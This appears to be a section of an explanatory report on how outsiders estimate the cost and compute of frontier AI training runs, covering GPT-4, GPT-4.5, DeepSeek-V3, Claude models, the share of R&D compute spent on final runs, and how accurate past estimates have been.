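Fleet estimates, like site estimates, are more useful for ruling out large runs in earlier years than in later ones. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, fewer than the 160,000 needed for a 90-day run of 10^27 FLOP. A year later, the same run would have taken about 40 percent of OpenAI's chips, and by the end of 2025 less than 10 percent.

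## Estimating what a training run costs

A fleet costs money whether or not its owner trains on it, so the cost of one run depends on how much of that money the estimator assigns to it. Press reports use "training cost" for at least four sums, and the largest can be 20 times the smallest for the same run. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimated all four. This study, from Epoch AI and Stanford University, was the most thorough of its kind when it appeared.

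### Four meanings of cost

GPT-4 illustrates how much the four sums differ. According to commonly cited second-hand figures, OpenAI trained it on 25,000 A100s for about 95 days, or about 57 million chip-hours.

Buying the cluster costs:

number of chips × chip price × server factor × network factor

An A100 cost $15,000 in 2020. A complete Nvidia server cost 1.66 times as much as its chips, and connecting the servers added 23 percent. That comes to about $30,600 per chip and $770 million for the cluster. Cottier and colleagues estimate the cluster's cost at $800 million.

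The cluster still has value when the run ends, so the second meaning of cost is the amortized share, the part of its value that the run uses up:

value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 hours per year × 0.32 + energy

The 0.32 comes from the trend in performance per dollar, which improves by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip loses about 28 percent of its value in its first year. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, when the A100 was already two years old. By the start of the run, $30,600 of equipment was worth about $17,400:

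- $17,400 × 57 million ÷ 8,760 × 0.32 = about $36 million
- 57 million hours × 0.66 kW × $0.08 per kWh = about $3 million for energy

The energy line assumes that each chip, including its share of the server, is rated at 800 W and draws 75 percent of that on average, with a facility overhead factor of 1.1. The total cost is close to the study's own figure of $40 million.

Renting is simpler:

price per chip-hour × chip-hours

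Cottier and colleagues' estimate for BLOOM, an open model from the same year, works out to $1.71 per A100-hour. At that price, GPT-4's chip-hours would cost about $98 million.

The full development cost adds experiments and people:

(amortized hardware + energy) × experiment factor + staff

The experiment factor covers failed runs, smaller models and testing. Cottier and colleagues put it between 1.2 and 4, and the median of 2.2 brings GPT-4's hardware cost to $90 million. To estimate staff cost, they multiplied the number of people credited on the model by a guess at the share of their time they spent on it and by typical pay. GPT-4 had 284 credited contributors. At the median values of 20 percent of their time and $330,000 a year in pay, staff cost about $19 million for each year of development.

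| Meaning of cost | GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Buying the cluster | $770 million |
| Amortized share, with energy | $40 million |
| Renting the same chip-hours | $98 million |
| Full development | $140 million to $190 million |

The last row is the $90 million hardware cost divided by hardware's share of total cost in the four models the study examined this way.

The purchase price shows how much capital a newcomer needs. For the cost of a run, Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortized figure, because big developers own their chips or negotiate better prices than cloud companies advertise. But OpenAI rented its chips from Microsoft, so the amortized figure is closer to Microsoft's cost than to OpenAI's bill. The amortized figure also leaves out the cost of the building. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, servers make up only 60 percent of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data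 centre, though Cottier and colleagues also count networking and energy, which are part of the other 40 percent.

### How fast costs have grown

Cottier and colleagues selected 41 models from a database of 796 notable ones. Each was released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and was among the ten most compute-intensive models at the time. They combined these with 142 historical prices for 24 types of chip. The amortized cost of frontier runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (90 percent interval: 2.0 to 2.9). Training compute grew about twice as fast, mainly because newer chips perform more operations per dollar.

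The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the estimates of individual costs. Using rental prices gives almost the same growth rate, 2.5-fold a year, even though it makes the average run look twice as expensive. Changing the depreciation rate also has little effect, because with faster depreciation a run uses up a larger share of the equipment's value, but the equipment was already worth less.

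The estimates for Google's models are the least reliable because Google doesn't sell its TPUs. Cottier and colleagues instead priced each chip at the geometric mean of its manufacturing cost and the price of a comparable GPU. For the TPU v4, these were about $2,200 and $12,100, which gave roughly $5,200. That helps explain why they put Gemini Ultra at $30 million, less than GPT-4, although Epoch AI estimates that Gemini Ultra took more than twice as much compute. Excluding models trained on TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year.

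They worked out full development costs for GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B, Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3:

| Component | Share of cost | Share without equity |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 47 to 64 percent | 61 to 76 percent |
| Research staff | 29 to 49 percent | 19 to 33 percent |
| Energy | 2 to 6 percent | 2 to 7 percent |

Equity here means the stock that employees receive as part of their pay. Nobody outside the companies knows what it was worth, and its value is especially uncertain at a young company like OpenAI. Gemini Ultra has the highest proportion of staff costs, but this may be an overestimate because Google credited 941 people, many of whom probably did very little work on the model.

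The estimates could be checked against real spending for only two models. BLOOM's final run probably cost about $1.2 million, judging by its share of the project's energy use and the size of the project's grant. The amortized estimate was $0.8 million and the rental estimate $2 million. For OPT-175B, the cost calculated from Meta's training log is $1.98 million, compared with an amortized estimate of $0.7 million and a rental estimate of $1.5 million. Cottier and colleagues give their amortized estimates for GPU-trained models a 90 percent interval of 0.3 to 4 times the central value, which for GPT-4 is $12 million to $160 million.

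### GPT-4.5

Epoch AI had better evidence about GPT-4.5's cluster and schedule than about its FLOP, so it estimated the cost directly. It identified the cluster as Microsoft's site in Goodyear, Arizona, sized it partly from satellite images, and thought the run had probably lasted from May to September 2024. For each input it gave a 10th and a 90th percentile:

| Input | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
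| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

The midpoints are geometric, so each is the same factor above the low value as below the high one. Multiplying them gives about 185 million chip-hours and a rental cost of about $390 million. Ordinary averages would give a rental cost of $480 million.

Multiplying the three low values gives $130 million, and the three high ones give $1.2 billion. That range is too wide because, if the inputs are independent, the chance that all three are below their 10th percentile is only one in a thousand. The inputs are uncertain by factors of about 1.6, 1.35 and 1.4 in either direction. If each follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, they combine to a factor of about 1.9, so the 80 percent range for the cost is roughly $200 million to $750 million. The range would be slightly narrower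 if a larger cluster would have let OpenAI finish sooner.

Epoch AI's later estimates are consistent with the middle of this range. In a September 2025 article, Epoch AI estimated that Grok 4 cost around $500 million and expected GPT-4.5 to have cost slightly less. If OpenAI paid the same hourly price as xAI, which used 246 million chip-hours for Grok 4, GPT-4.5's 185 million chip-hours would have cost about $375 million. Epoch AI also used a figure of $200 million for GPT-4.5's pretraining in the article, but only in an illustrative example.

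At 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 185 million H100-hours perform about 2.6×10^26 FLOP, four times the benchmark-based figure of 6.4×10^25 in Epoch AI's list. Starting from the listed figure and assuming normal utilization gives a cost of only $95 million, so a quoted cost for GPT-4.5 is hard to interpret without knowing which compute estimate it uses.

### The billion-dollar run

Cottier and colleagues predicted that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. They started from GPT-4's cost of $40 million in March 2023 and assumed growth of 2.4-fold a year. Amodei had predicted in April 2024 that a developer would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained that year, probably cost less than half that amount.

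Epoch AI's $500 million estimate for Grok 4 comes to $2 per H100-hour, so it looks like a rental cost. Rental estimates in the study were about twice the amortized ones, which would put Grok 4's amortized cost nearer $250 million. That is slightly below the study's trend for amortized costs, which gives about $300 million for July 2025.

Estimates for 2026 are only guesses. The online forecasters who put Claude Mythos and OpenAI's Spud near 10^27 FLOP assumed the equivalent of 200,000 H100s running for three months, or 432 million chip-hours. Renting them at $2 an hour would cost about $860 million, and the amortized cost might be half that. A six-month run would double both costs. The prediction could therefore be right or a year early, and nobody outside the companies can tell which. Anthropic could afford a billion-dollar run, since it spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter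 of 2026 alone.

Buying the equipment for such a run costs much more. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and equip, so the 300 megawatts in the forecasters' guess would cost around $11 billion.

### From cost to compute

When a developer discloses a cost but no hardware, an estimator can run the rental formula backwards:

training compute = cost ÷ price per chip-hour × 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization

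Epoch AI did this for Mistral Large, a closed model that the French company Mistral released in February 2024. As Axios' *How Mistral became French for AI* (2024) reports, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had cost only around $20 million to train. Epoch AI combined this with the prices of Scaleway, a cloud provider, and got 1.1×10^25 FLOP. If the chips were H100s running at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, that result corresponds to a price of about $2.60 an hour:

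- $20 million ÷ $2.60 = 7.7 million chip-hours
- 7.7×10^6 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 × 0.4 = 1.1×10^25 FLOP

The estimate depends on what Mensch meant by cost and on the hourly price Mistral paid. If his $20 million included experiments and was 2.2 times the cost of the final run, that run took only 5×10^24 FLOP. If Mistral instead had a private deal at $1.50 an hour and spent everything on the final run, it took 1.9×10^25 FLOP. Mensch had a reason to define cost narrowly, because he was presenting Mistral as unusually efficient with money and contrasted his figure with $50 million or more for OpenAI's models.

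### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

DeepSeek was much more explicit about what its cost figure meant, but many readers misunderstood it. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) says training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with slower connections between chips. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, on a cluster of 2,048 chips in just under two months. Training on longer inputs took 119,000 hours and post-training only 5,000. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, which gives a total of $5.576 million.

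The figure is therefore a hypothetical rental cost for the final run. DeepSeek wrote in the same passage that it left out earlier research and experiments "on architectures, algorithms, or data". The figure also excludes staff costs and the training of R1, the teacher model for V3. Buying the cluster would have cost far more, perhaps $40 million at $20,000 per chip.

The chip-hours are plausible. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 3.3×10^24 FLOP. Doing that in 2.664 million chip-hours requires 35 percent of the H800's peak 16-bit throughput, or half that share of its 8-bit peak. DeepSeek did much of the work in 8-bit. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) predicted about 2.5 million hours from general formulas, though its cost estimate was $2.9 million because it assumed a lower price per hour. Neither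 check is fully independent of DeepSeek, because anyone can verify V3's size from its downloadable weights, but both checks also rely on a token count that only DeepSeek can confirm.

Few people outside the field noticed the report until January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1 and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17 percent. Commentators compared the $6 million with the billions that American companies were spending. Gregory Allen testified to the US House of Representatives that many of them took DeepSeek's efficiency as proof that US export controls had failed and that advanced AI didn't need huge numbers of chips. He saw some merit in the first claim but called the second wrong.

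Some critics went further and accused DeepSeek of misreporting the cost, which Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* calls implausible. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek Debates* estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion, with another $944 million to operate them. TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI costs far exceed $5.5 million claim* presented this as a refutation of the reported training cost. But the $1.6 billion is the purchase price of all the servers. According to TechSpot, DeepSeek shares them with High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind it, and uses them for trading and serving customers as well as research. The estimate therefore doesn't contradict the reported figure, which covers renting 2,048 chips for two months.

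In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepted the $6 million figure but disputed the comparison. He wrote that Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a few tens of millions of dollars, so the right ratio was nowhere near a thousand. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year and that V3 was about a factor of two behind the best American models. Together, these guesses imply that a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much as those models had a year earlier. If "a few tens of millions" means $30 million to $50 million, V3 cost between about an eighth and a fifth as much, which fits. Amodei runs a competitor and was arguing for stricter export controls, and both of his factors are guesses, but he is right to distinguish the cost of a model from the spending of a company.

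Pricing other developers' chip-hours at the same $2 gives a fairer comparison. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists the chip-hours for gpt-oss-120b and for Apertus-70B, an open model trained on H200s, which have more memory than H100s. Meta published the chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B.

| Model | Stated chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.1 million | $4.2 million |
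| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.8 million | $5.6 million |
| Apertus-70B | about 6 million | $12 million |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.8 million | $62 million |

V3 cost far less to train than Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b eight months after V3, and it cost even less to train by the same measure.

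## The final run as a share of research spending

A developer that already had DeepSeek's recipe could train V3 again for about $5.6 million, but working out the recipe cost extra, as it does for every developer.

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists other uses of R&D compute: experiments at various scales, generating synthetic data, testing ideas before committing to a final run, and training models that the company never releases. Failed jobs and debugging also use compute, and outsiders can see almost none of this activity. Researchers try most ideas on small models because a full-size test would take as much compute as the final run. Even so, 300 tests that each use 1 percent of the final run's compute would together use three times as much as the final run.

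### OpenAI in 2024

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 and that about a tenth of it went to final runs. Epoch AI based the total on documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024 and journalists later saw. According to Epoch AI, the documents showed $3 billion for training, $1 billion for research and $1.8 billion for running models for users. The figures for the last quarter were projections.

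OpenAI also amortized its research bill over "multiple years", so the research figure covers only the part it recorded as a 2024 expense. Epoch AI assumed a two-year schedule and doubled the figure to $2 billion. It then combined research with training, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates them. Final runs took about 12 percent of R&D compute if the research bill was $1 billion, and 8 percent if it was $3 billion.

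Epoch AI estimated the cost of the final runs for models that OpenAI released or announced between the end of March 2024 and the end of March 2025, dates chosen to allow for the delay between training and release. It estimated GPT-4.5's cost from its training cluster and the other models' costs from ranges of training compute. The table uses the geometric midpoint of each range, assuming 40 percent utilization in 16-bit arithmetic and a price of $2.12 per H100-hour.

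| Model | Epoch AI's range | Cost at midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | from cluster size and duration | $390 million |
| GPT-4o | 1×10^25 to 5×10^25 FLOP | $33 million |
| Sora Turbo | 1×10^24 to 1×10^26 FLOP | $15 million |
| GPT-4o mini | 1×10^24 to 1×10^25 FLOP | $5 million |
| Other models, mostly updates of GPT-4o | 1 to 100 percent of GPT-4o | $3 million |
| o1, o3 and related reasoning models | 1 to 30 percent of their base models | $2 million |

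These final runs add up to about $450 million, or 9 percent of the $5 billion spent on R&D compute, close to Epoch AI's result of 9.6 percent. GPT-4.5 accounts for nearly nine-tenths of the total, so the share depends mainly on one uncertain estimate. If GPT-4.5 cost between $200 million and $750 million, final runs took between 5 and 16 percent. Even with every input at its high value, including $3 per chip-hour, final runs would have cost about $1.7 billion, a third of R&D compute spending. The share may therefore differ from a tenth, but it is unlikely to be close to half.

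OpenAI's later accounts make the $5 billion look reasonable. In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the journalist Ed Zitron (2026) says he obtained audited financial documents and the Financial Times verified them. Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, reports total research and development expenses from these documents of $7.81 billion for 2024 and $19.18 billion for 2025. These totals include staff, so $5 billion of compute in 2024 would leave $2.8 billion for staff and everything else. Even if the whole $7.81 billion had gone to compute, the final runs would have been about 6 percent of it.

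### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax and Z.ai had to disclose their R&D compute spending in their prospectuses, so their totals are more reliable than OpenAI's. Denain and Wu still had to estimate the cost of the final runs, mostly by converting the FLOP figures in Epoch AI's database into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price.

The estimate assumes H800 chips at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and 15 to 35 percent utilization in pretraining. At the midpoints, 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic costs about $2.6 million. The calculation was repeated 50,000 times with different random values, each time using the same price and pretraining utilization for every model, because a company that pays too much for one training run probably pays too much for the others.

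| Company and spending period | R&D compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $480 million | 9.6 percent |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | $32 million | 22.6 percent |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | $27 million | 12.3 percent |

The dollar figures for final runs are the shares multiplied by the totals. As they did for OpenAI, Denain and Wu matched each spending period to models released about a quarter later.

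MiniMax's share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video generator whose training compute nobody outside the company knows. Denain and Wu estimate that it cost $18 million, with a 90 percent interval from $5 million to $51 million. They consider the central figure reasonable because Hailuo brought in 32.7 percent of MiniMax's revenue and companies tend to spend more on training commercially important models. This is weak evidence for an estimate that makes up more than half of the $32 million. Denain and Wu say about 40 percent, which doesn't match their overall share, though medians from a simulation needn't add up exactly. If Hailuo 02 cost $51 million, final runs would take slightly less than half of MiniMax's R&D compute. Removing all Hailuo models from the numerator lowers the share to 12.2 percent, which is too low because the denominator still includes the research behind them.

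Epoch AI's separate breakdown of company spending gives MiniMax's R&D compute as $142 million for the first three quarters of 2025, but Denain and Wu give almost the same sum for a period one quarter longer. If the three-quarter figure is right, the total for four quarters must be higher and MiniMax's share lower than 22.6 percent.

The choice of spending period affects Z.ai's share because its spending grew so fast. The same breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the half-year before. If Denain and Wu had used a period one quarter later and spending had stayed at the early-2025 rate, total spending would be about $290 million and the final run's share would be 9 percent. Z.ai's total also covers only fees to outside computing providers, so including any research on its own equipment would lower the share further.

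Reinforcement learning adds some uncertainty to both companies' figures. Denain and Wu put utilization during reinforcement learning at 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix. Using the midpoint of the second range instead of the first makes each FLOP of reinforcement learning about three times as expensive, which would raise the final runs' share for a model trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

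All three figures are shares of spending, and the final run's share of FLOP is probably higher in each case. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs because the chips sit idle between jobs or while someone fixes a fault. For example, if final runs get 40 percent utilization and everything else gets 20 percent, a final run that accounts for 10 percent of the spending performs 18 percent of the FLOP.

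### Total compute spending

Epoch AI's figures also show how some developers divide their compute spending between R&D and running models for users:

| Company and period | R&D compute | Compute for users | R&D share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74 percent |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60 percent |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79 percent |
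| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95 percent |

The Anthropic row comes from press reports in December 2025 and is less certain. Epoch AI took the reported training bill to mean all R&D compute and worked out the cost of serving users from a reported profit margin.

Anthropic's prospectus has since given a firmer total. Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports that the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, three times as much as in 2024 and 8 percent more than the two press figures combined. Quarterly figures come from an amended prospectus that Anthropic filed on 2 November 2026. Sacra, which researches private companies, lists $9.863 billion for the third quarter and $18.808 billion for the first nine months, compared with $4.381 billion in the same months of 2025. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives a matching nine-month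 increase of 329 percent.

| Year | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | not included | $433 million |
| 2024 | $6.8 billion | about $2.4 billion |
| 2025 | $16.3 billion | $7.33 billion |
| 2026 | about $50 billion (planned) | $18.8 billion (nine months) |

The OpenAI figures for 2024 and 2025 come from press reports and estimates, and Epoch AI describes the $50 billion as a commitment. The figures are consistent with the threefold annual growth that Epoch AI reports for OpenAI. Anthropic's annualized spending in the third quarter of 2026 was about 91 times its 2023 total. That is roughly fourfold growth per year over a little more than three years, in line with the rate Epoch AI reports for Anthropic.

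Anthropic's prospectus gives no separate figure for training, but Tom's Hardware estimated that training, research and internal use together took at least 51 percent of compute spending in the first half of 2025 and 66 percent a year later. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, a Swedish article citing the Financial Times, similarly reports that about 25 percent of capacity serves paying customers. Anthropic's research and development expenses totaled $9.74 billion in the first half of 2026, according to R&D World. If that total includes all of the $5.93 billion of compute that Tom's Hardware estimated, compute was about 61 percent of it, close to OpenAI's 64 percent in 2024.

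These figures allow a rough test of the guess that Claude Mythos took about 10^27 FLOP to train. Anthropic spent about $6.3 billion on compute from October 2025 to March 2026. If 60 percent of that went to R&D, the R&D compute budget was $3.8 billion. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of the guessed size would have cost $860 million, or 23 percent of that budget. At the $1.10 that Anthropic seems to have paid on average, it would have cost $475 million, or 13 percent. Both shares are high for a single model but not implausible, so Anthropic's spending doesn't rule out the guess.

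### Adding up published models

Adding up the training compute that databases list for a company's released models can underestimate its research compute by a factor of 10 or even 100. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. Apart from GPT-4.5, the OpenAI models in the table of final runs cost about $58 million in total, using the midpoint estimates. A sum of only the models released in 2024 would leave out GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025, and would put OpenAI's spending for the year at tens of millions of dollars. Including GPT-4.5 would still leave out nine-tenths of the spending.

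The word "training" can hide the gap, because much of what OpenAI recorded as training in 2024 was probably experimental. Its $3 billion training bill that year would have paid for about 30 runs at GPT-4's rental cost of $98 million, and OpenAI released far fewer large models than that.

One group of researchers used published models in this way to study how easily AI companies can replace researchers with compute. Their method gave OpenAI about 1.3×10^25 FLOP of research compute, worth perhaps $30 million, although the company reported at least $1 billion of research compute for 2024 alone. They had fitted an equation of this form:

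ln(K ÷ L) = constant + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

Here K is research compute, L is the number of researchers, w is their pay, r is the price of compute, and σ measures how readily companies substitute one for the other. If the true amount of compute is q times the measured amount, the equation becomes:

ln(K ÷ L) = constant − ln q + σ × ln(w ÷ r)

The researchers replied to critics that the missing compute changes the constant but not σ, provided that q doesn't vary with researchers' pay relative to the price of compute (w ÷ r). The algebra is right, but q may well vary with w ÷ r, which rises over time as compute gets cheaper relative to pay. If developers have also been running more experiments for each model they release, q has risen too, and the estimate of σ will be too low.

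### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a company that can learn this from others should be able to catch up for much less than the leader spent. It can read papers, hear rumours, train on a better model's output, or study how that model behaves. Even knowing that something is possible saves some exploration. Final runs should therefore take up a larger share of followers' R&D compute.

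MiniMax fits this prediction. Anthropic has accused it of distilling Claude through more than 13 million exchanges, which would be one way to avoid research costs. Z.ai doesn't fit, since its share is close to OpenAI's. The testing company Andon Labs found that Z.ai's GLM-5 model often identifies itself as Claude, which hints that Z.ai also learned from Claude. But GLM-5 could have picked that up from AI-written text on the web, and Denain and Wu give this evidence little weight.

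Three companies are too few to settle the question, and MiniMax, the only one that supports the prediction, has the least certain share. Its share would be close to the other two if Hailuo 02 had cost $5 million. The companies also differ in size, products and business model, any of which could affect how much they experiment. OpenAI's share comes from a single year with one very large run, and it could be quite different in a year without one. A better test would follow the same companies over several years to see whether their shares fall as they approach the frontier.

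## How accurate the estimates have been

OpenAI has never published GPT-4's training compute, so nobody outside the company can measure the error in the usual estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI instead states how large an error it expects. Outsiders can check an estimate if the developer later discloses relevant information, but developers of closed models rarely do.

### Confidence grades

Epoch AI grades the estimates in its database as Confident, Likely or Speculative. These grades correspond to 90 percent intervals that extend a factor of 3, 10 or 31, respectively, in either direction.

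The table applies each grade to the GPT-4 figure. The last column gives the chance that, of two models with the same grade, the one with twice the recorded compute really took more. The calculation assumes that the errors in the two compute figures are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

| Grade | Interval around 2.1×10^25 FLOP | Chance that the model with twice the figure took more |
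|---|---|---|
| Confident | 7.0×10^24 to 6.3×10^25 | 77 percent |
| Likely | 2.1×10^24 to 2.1×10^26 | 64 percent |
| Speculative | 6.8×10^23 to 6.5×10^26 | 59 percent |

GPT-4's compute estimate has a grade of Speculative, so its interval runs from about twice GPT-3's compute to more than the estimate for Grok 4. The reported hardware would justify a much narrower range, so the grade makes more sense as an allowance for the chance that the reports are wrong.

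Quoting the GPT-4 estimate of 2.1×10^25 FLOP without its grade hides the uncertainty, because two significant figures suggest an accuracy of a few percent. If that estimate and the 3.8×10^25 FLOP estimate for GPT-4o are both graded Speculative, the grades alone imply only a 58 percent chance that GPT-4o took more compute, but a reader who sees only the figures will conclude that it took almost twice as much.

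Epoch AI's summaries sometimes leave out part of what its confidence grades mean. The introduction to its data describes Confident records as "accurate within a factor of 3x", without mentioning the 90 percent confidence level. If 1,000 records had that grade, about 100 should be further off. In its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI labels estimates "High-precision" or "Low-precision" without giving intervals for either label. It labels the estimate for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth High-precision, although it calls the figure preliminary because Meta was still training the model.

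Epoch AI assigns the grades by judgement. A record is Confident if the developer reported the figures or if only utilization is missing. It is usually Speculative if Epoch AI had to guess most of the inputs. Each record has a single grade, set by the least certain of training compute, parameter count and dataset size, so a model with a firm compute figure can have a poor grade because its parameter count is a guess. Deleting that guess would improve the grade without making the compute figure more accurate. Epoch AI adopted the numerical definition of the grades in June 2024.

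### Claude 3.7 Sonnet

In late February 2025, the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick described a new generation of models in his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He defined these "Gen3" models as those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, over ten times GPT-4's compute. He included xAI's Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released that day.

Anthropic then contacted Mollick. According to the note he added to his post, the company told him that the model "would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model" and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, though future models would be much bigger. He changed the post to call Claude an advanced model but not a Gen3 one. The corrected post still says that OpenAI's o3, then unreleased, seems to be a Gen3 model. Epoch AI gives no figure for o3.

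TechSpot repeated the claim, citing Mollick's post in an article that described Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 as Gen3 models with a huge increase in training compute. Willison (2025) reposted the correction on his blog on 2 March.

The disclosure was informal, and TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s latest flagship AI might not have been incredibly costly to train* reported that Anthropic had not yet replied to a request to confirm it. The disclosure is believable because Amodei had said much the same about the cost of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But Mollick's note doesn't make clear whether the cost covered only the final run.

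If the cost was $30 million, all of it went to the final run, and Anthropic paid $2 per H100-hour, the compute was:

- $30 million ÷ $2 = 15 million H100-hours
- 15×10^6 × 3,600 seconds × 989×10^12 FLOP/s × 0.4 = 2.1×10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI's recorded value is 3.4×10^25 FLOP, with a range from 1.1×10^25 to 1.0×10^26. Plausible inputs cover that whole range. For example, $20 million at $2.50 an hour gives 1.1×10^25 FLOP with the other assumptions unchanged, while $80 million at $2 an hour gives 1.0×10^26 if Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic at 35 percent utilization. At $1.50 an hour, the larger budget would pay for 1.3×10^26 FLOP. The remark about cost therefore doesn't quite rule out 10^26 FLOP, and Anthropic's direct denial is the stronger evidence.

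Mollick's threshold of 10^26 FLOP was about three times Epoch AI's central figure and five times the simple conversion. An error of that size would be normal in an estimate graded Likely, but it mattered here because he was using compute to sort models into generations, and it put Claude in the wrong generation.

The episode tested Mollick's claim but not Epoch AI's estimate, because Epoch AI calculated its range from Anthropic's remark about cost. Epoch AI's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a better test because it was based on benchmark scores. That estimate, 3.6×10^25 FLOP, would take about 25 million H100-hours, or $51 million at $2 an hour, which fits Amodei's "a few $10M's". Amodei also said that training had not involved a larger or more expensive model, so there is no compute from a teacher model to add. However, any estimate between about 1.4×10^25 and 5.7×10^25 FLOP would have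 fitted equally well, since that range corresponds to costs of $20 million to $80 million.

### Chips and spending

Companies disclose numbers of chips and amounts of money more often than FLOP, so outsiders have a better record to judge for these:

| Quantity | Outside figure | Disclosed figure | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hopper GPUs shipped through October 2025 | 4.3 million | 4.0 million | 8 percent too high |
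| Nvidia Blackwell GPUs shipped through October 2025 | 2.54 million | 3.0 million | 15 percent too low |
| Amazon Trainium 2 chips | 2.5 million | 1.4 million | 1.8 times too high |
| GPUs at Colossus 1 | 230,000 | more than 220,000 | less than 5 percent too high |
| Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 | $6.8 billion | $7.33 billion | 7 percent too low |

The chip estimates come from Epoch AI, and some of the matches are weak evidence of accuracy. Epoch AI adjusted its Hopper prices after Nvidia's disclosure, and it took the number of GPUs at Colossus 1 largely from Elon Musk. The Trainium 2 error is more informative, because Epoch AI's researchers had been relatively confident that the total was above 2 million.

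The spending estimate came from press reports, and the disclosed total came from the draft prospectus described in The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Part of the gap could come from differences in what the two totals include.

Outsiders can't use Anthropic's public filing of October 2026 to check the estimate for any single model. Tom's Hardware used it to separate the cost of serving customers from other compute costs, but the remainder still combines training, research and internal use. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Outsiders couldn't have worked out this delay from spending, and anyone who assumed that Anthropic would start a large run as soon as it had the chips would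 have dated the model too early.

### The 2019 emissions estimate

Google's published measurements revealed a much larger error. In 2019, Emma Strubell and two colleagues estimated that a neural architecture search at Google had caused emissions equivalent to 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In this kind of search, software trains thousands of candidate designs to find a better one. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) reports that the search found the Evolved Transformer, which matched the original Transformer's quality and was about 1.3 times as fast.

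In 2021, David Patterson and colleagues, including the researchers who had run the search, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*. The earlier estimate was 88 times too high. Strubell and colleagues had used the correct number of training steps, 979 million, but other inputs differed from what Google had done:

| Input | 2019 estimate | Actual search | Effect on the estimate |
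|---|---|---|---|
| Chips training each candidate | 8 | 1 | 8 times too high |
| Hours per training step on an Nvidia P100 | 0.00028 | 0.00012 | 2.3 times too high |
| Type of chip | Nvidia P100 | Google TPU v2 | 3.3 times too high |
| Facility overhead | 1.58 | 1.10 | 1.4 times too high |
| Emissions per kWh | 0.423 kg | 0.431 kg | 2 percent too low |

The errors in the first two rows arose because Strubell and colleagues misunderstood Google's search procedure. Google had searched with a smaller version of the model and batches an eighth of the size, then scaled up the best designs, but they assumed that it had trained every candidate at full scale. Patterson and colleagues concede that the Google paper scattered the necessary details over several subsections. The other differences weren't really misreadings, because the 2019 estimate was for a hypothetical search on P100s in an average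 American data centre. Google had an interest in a lower figure, but its researchers published the calculation step by step, and Strubell made suggestions for their paper.

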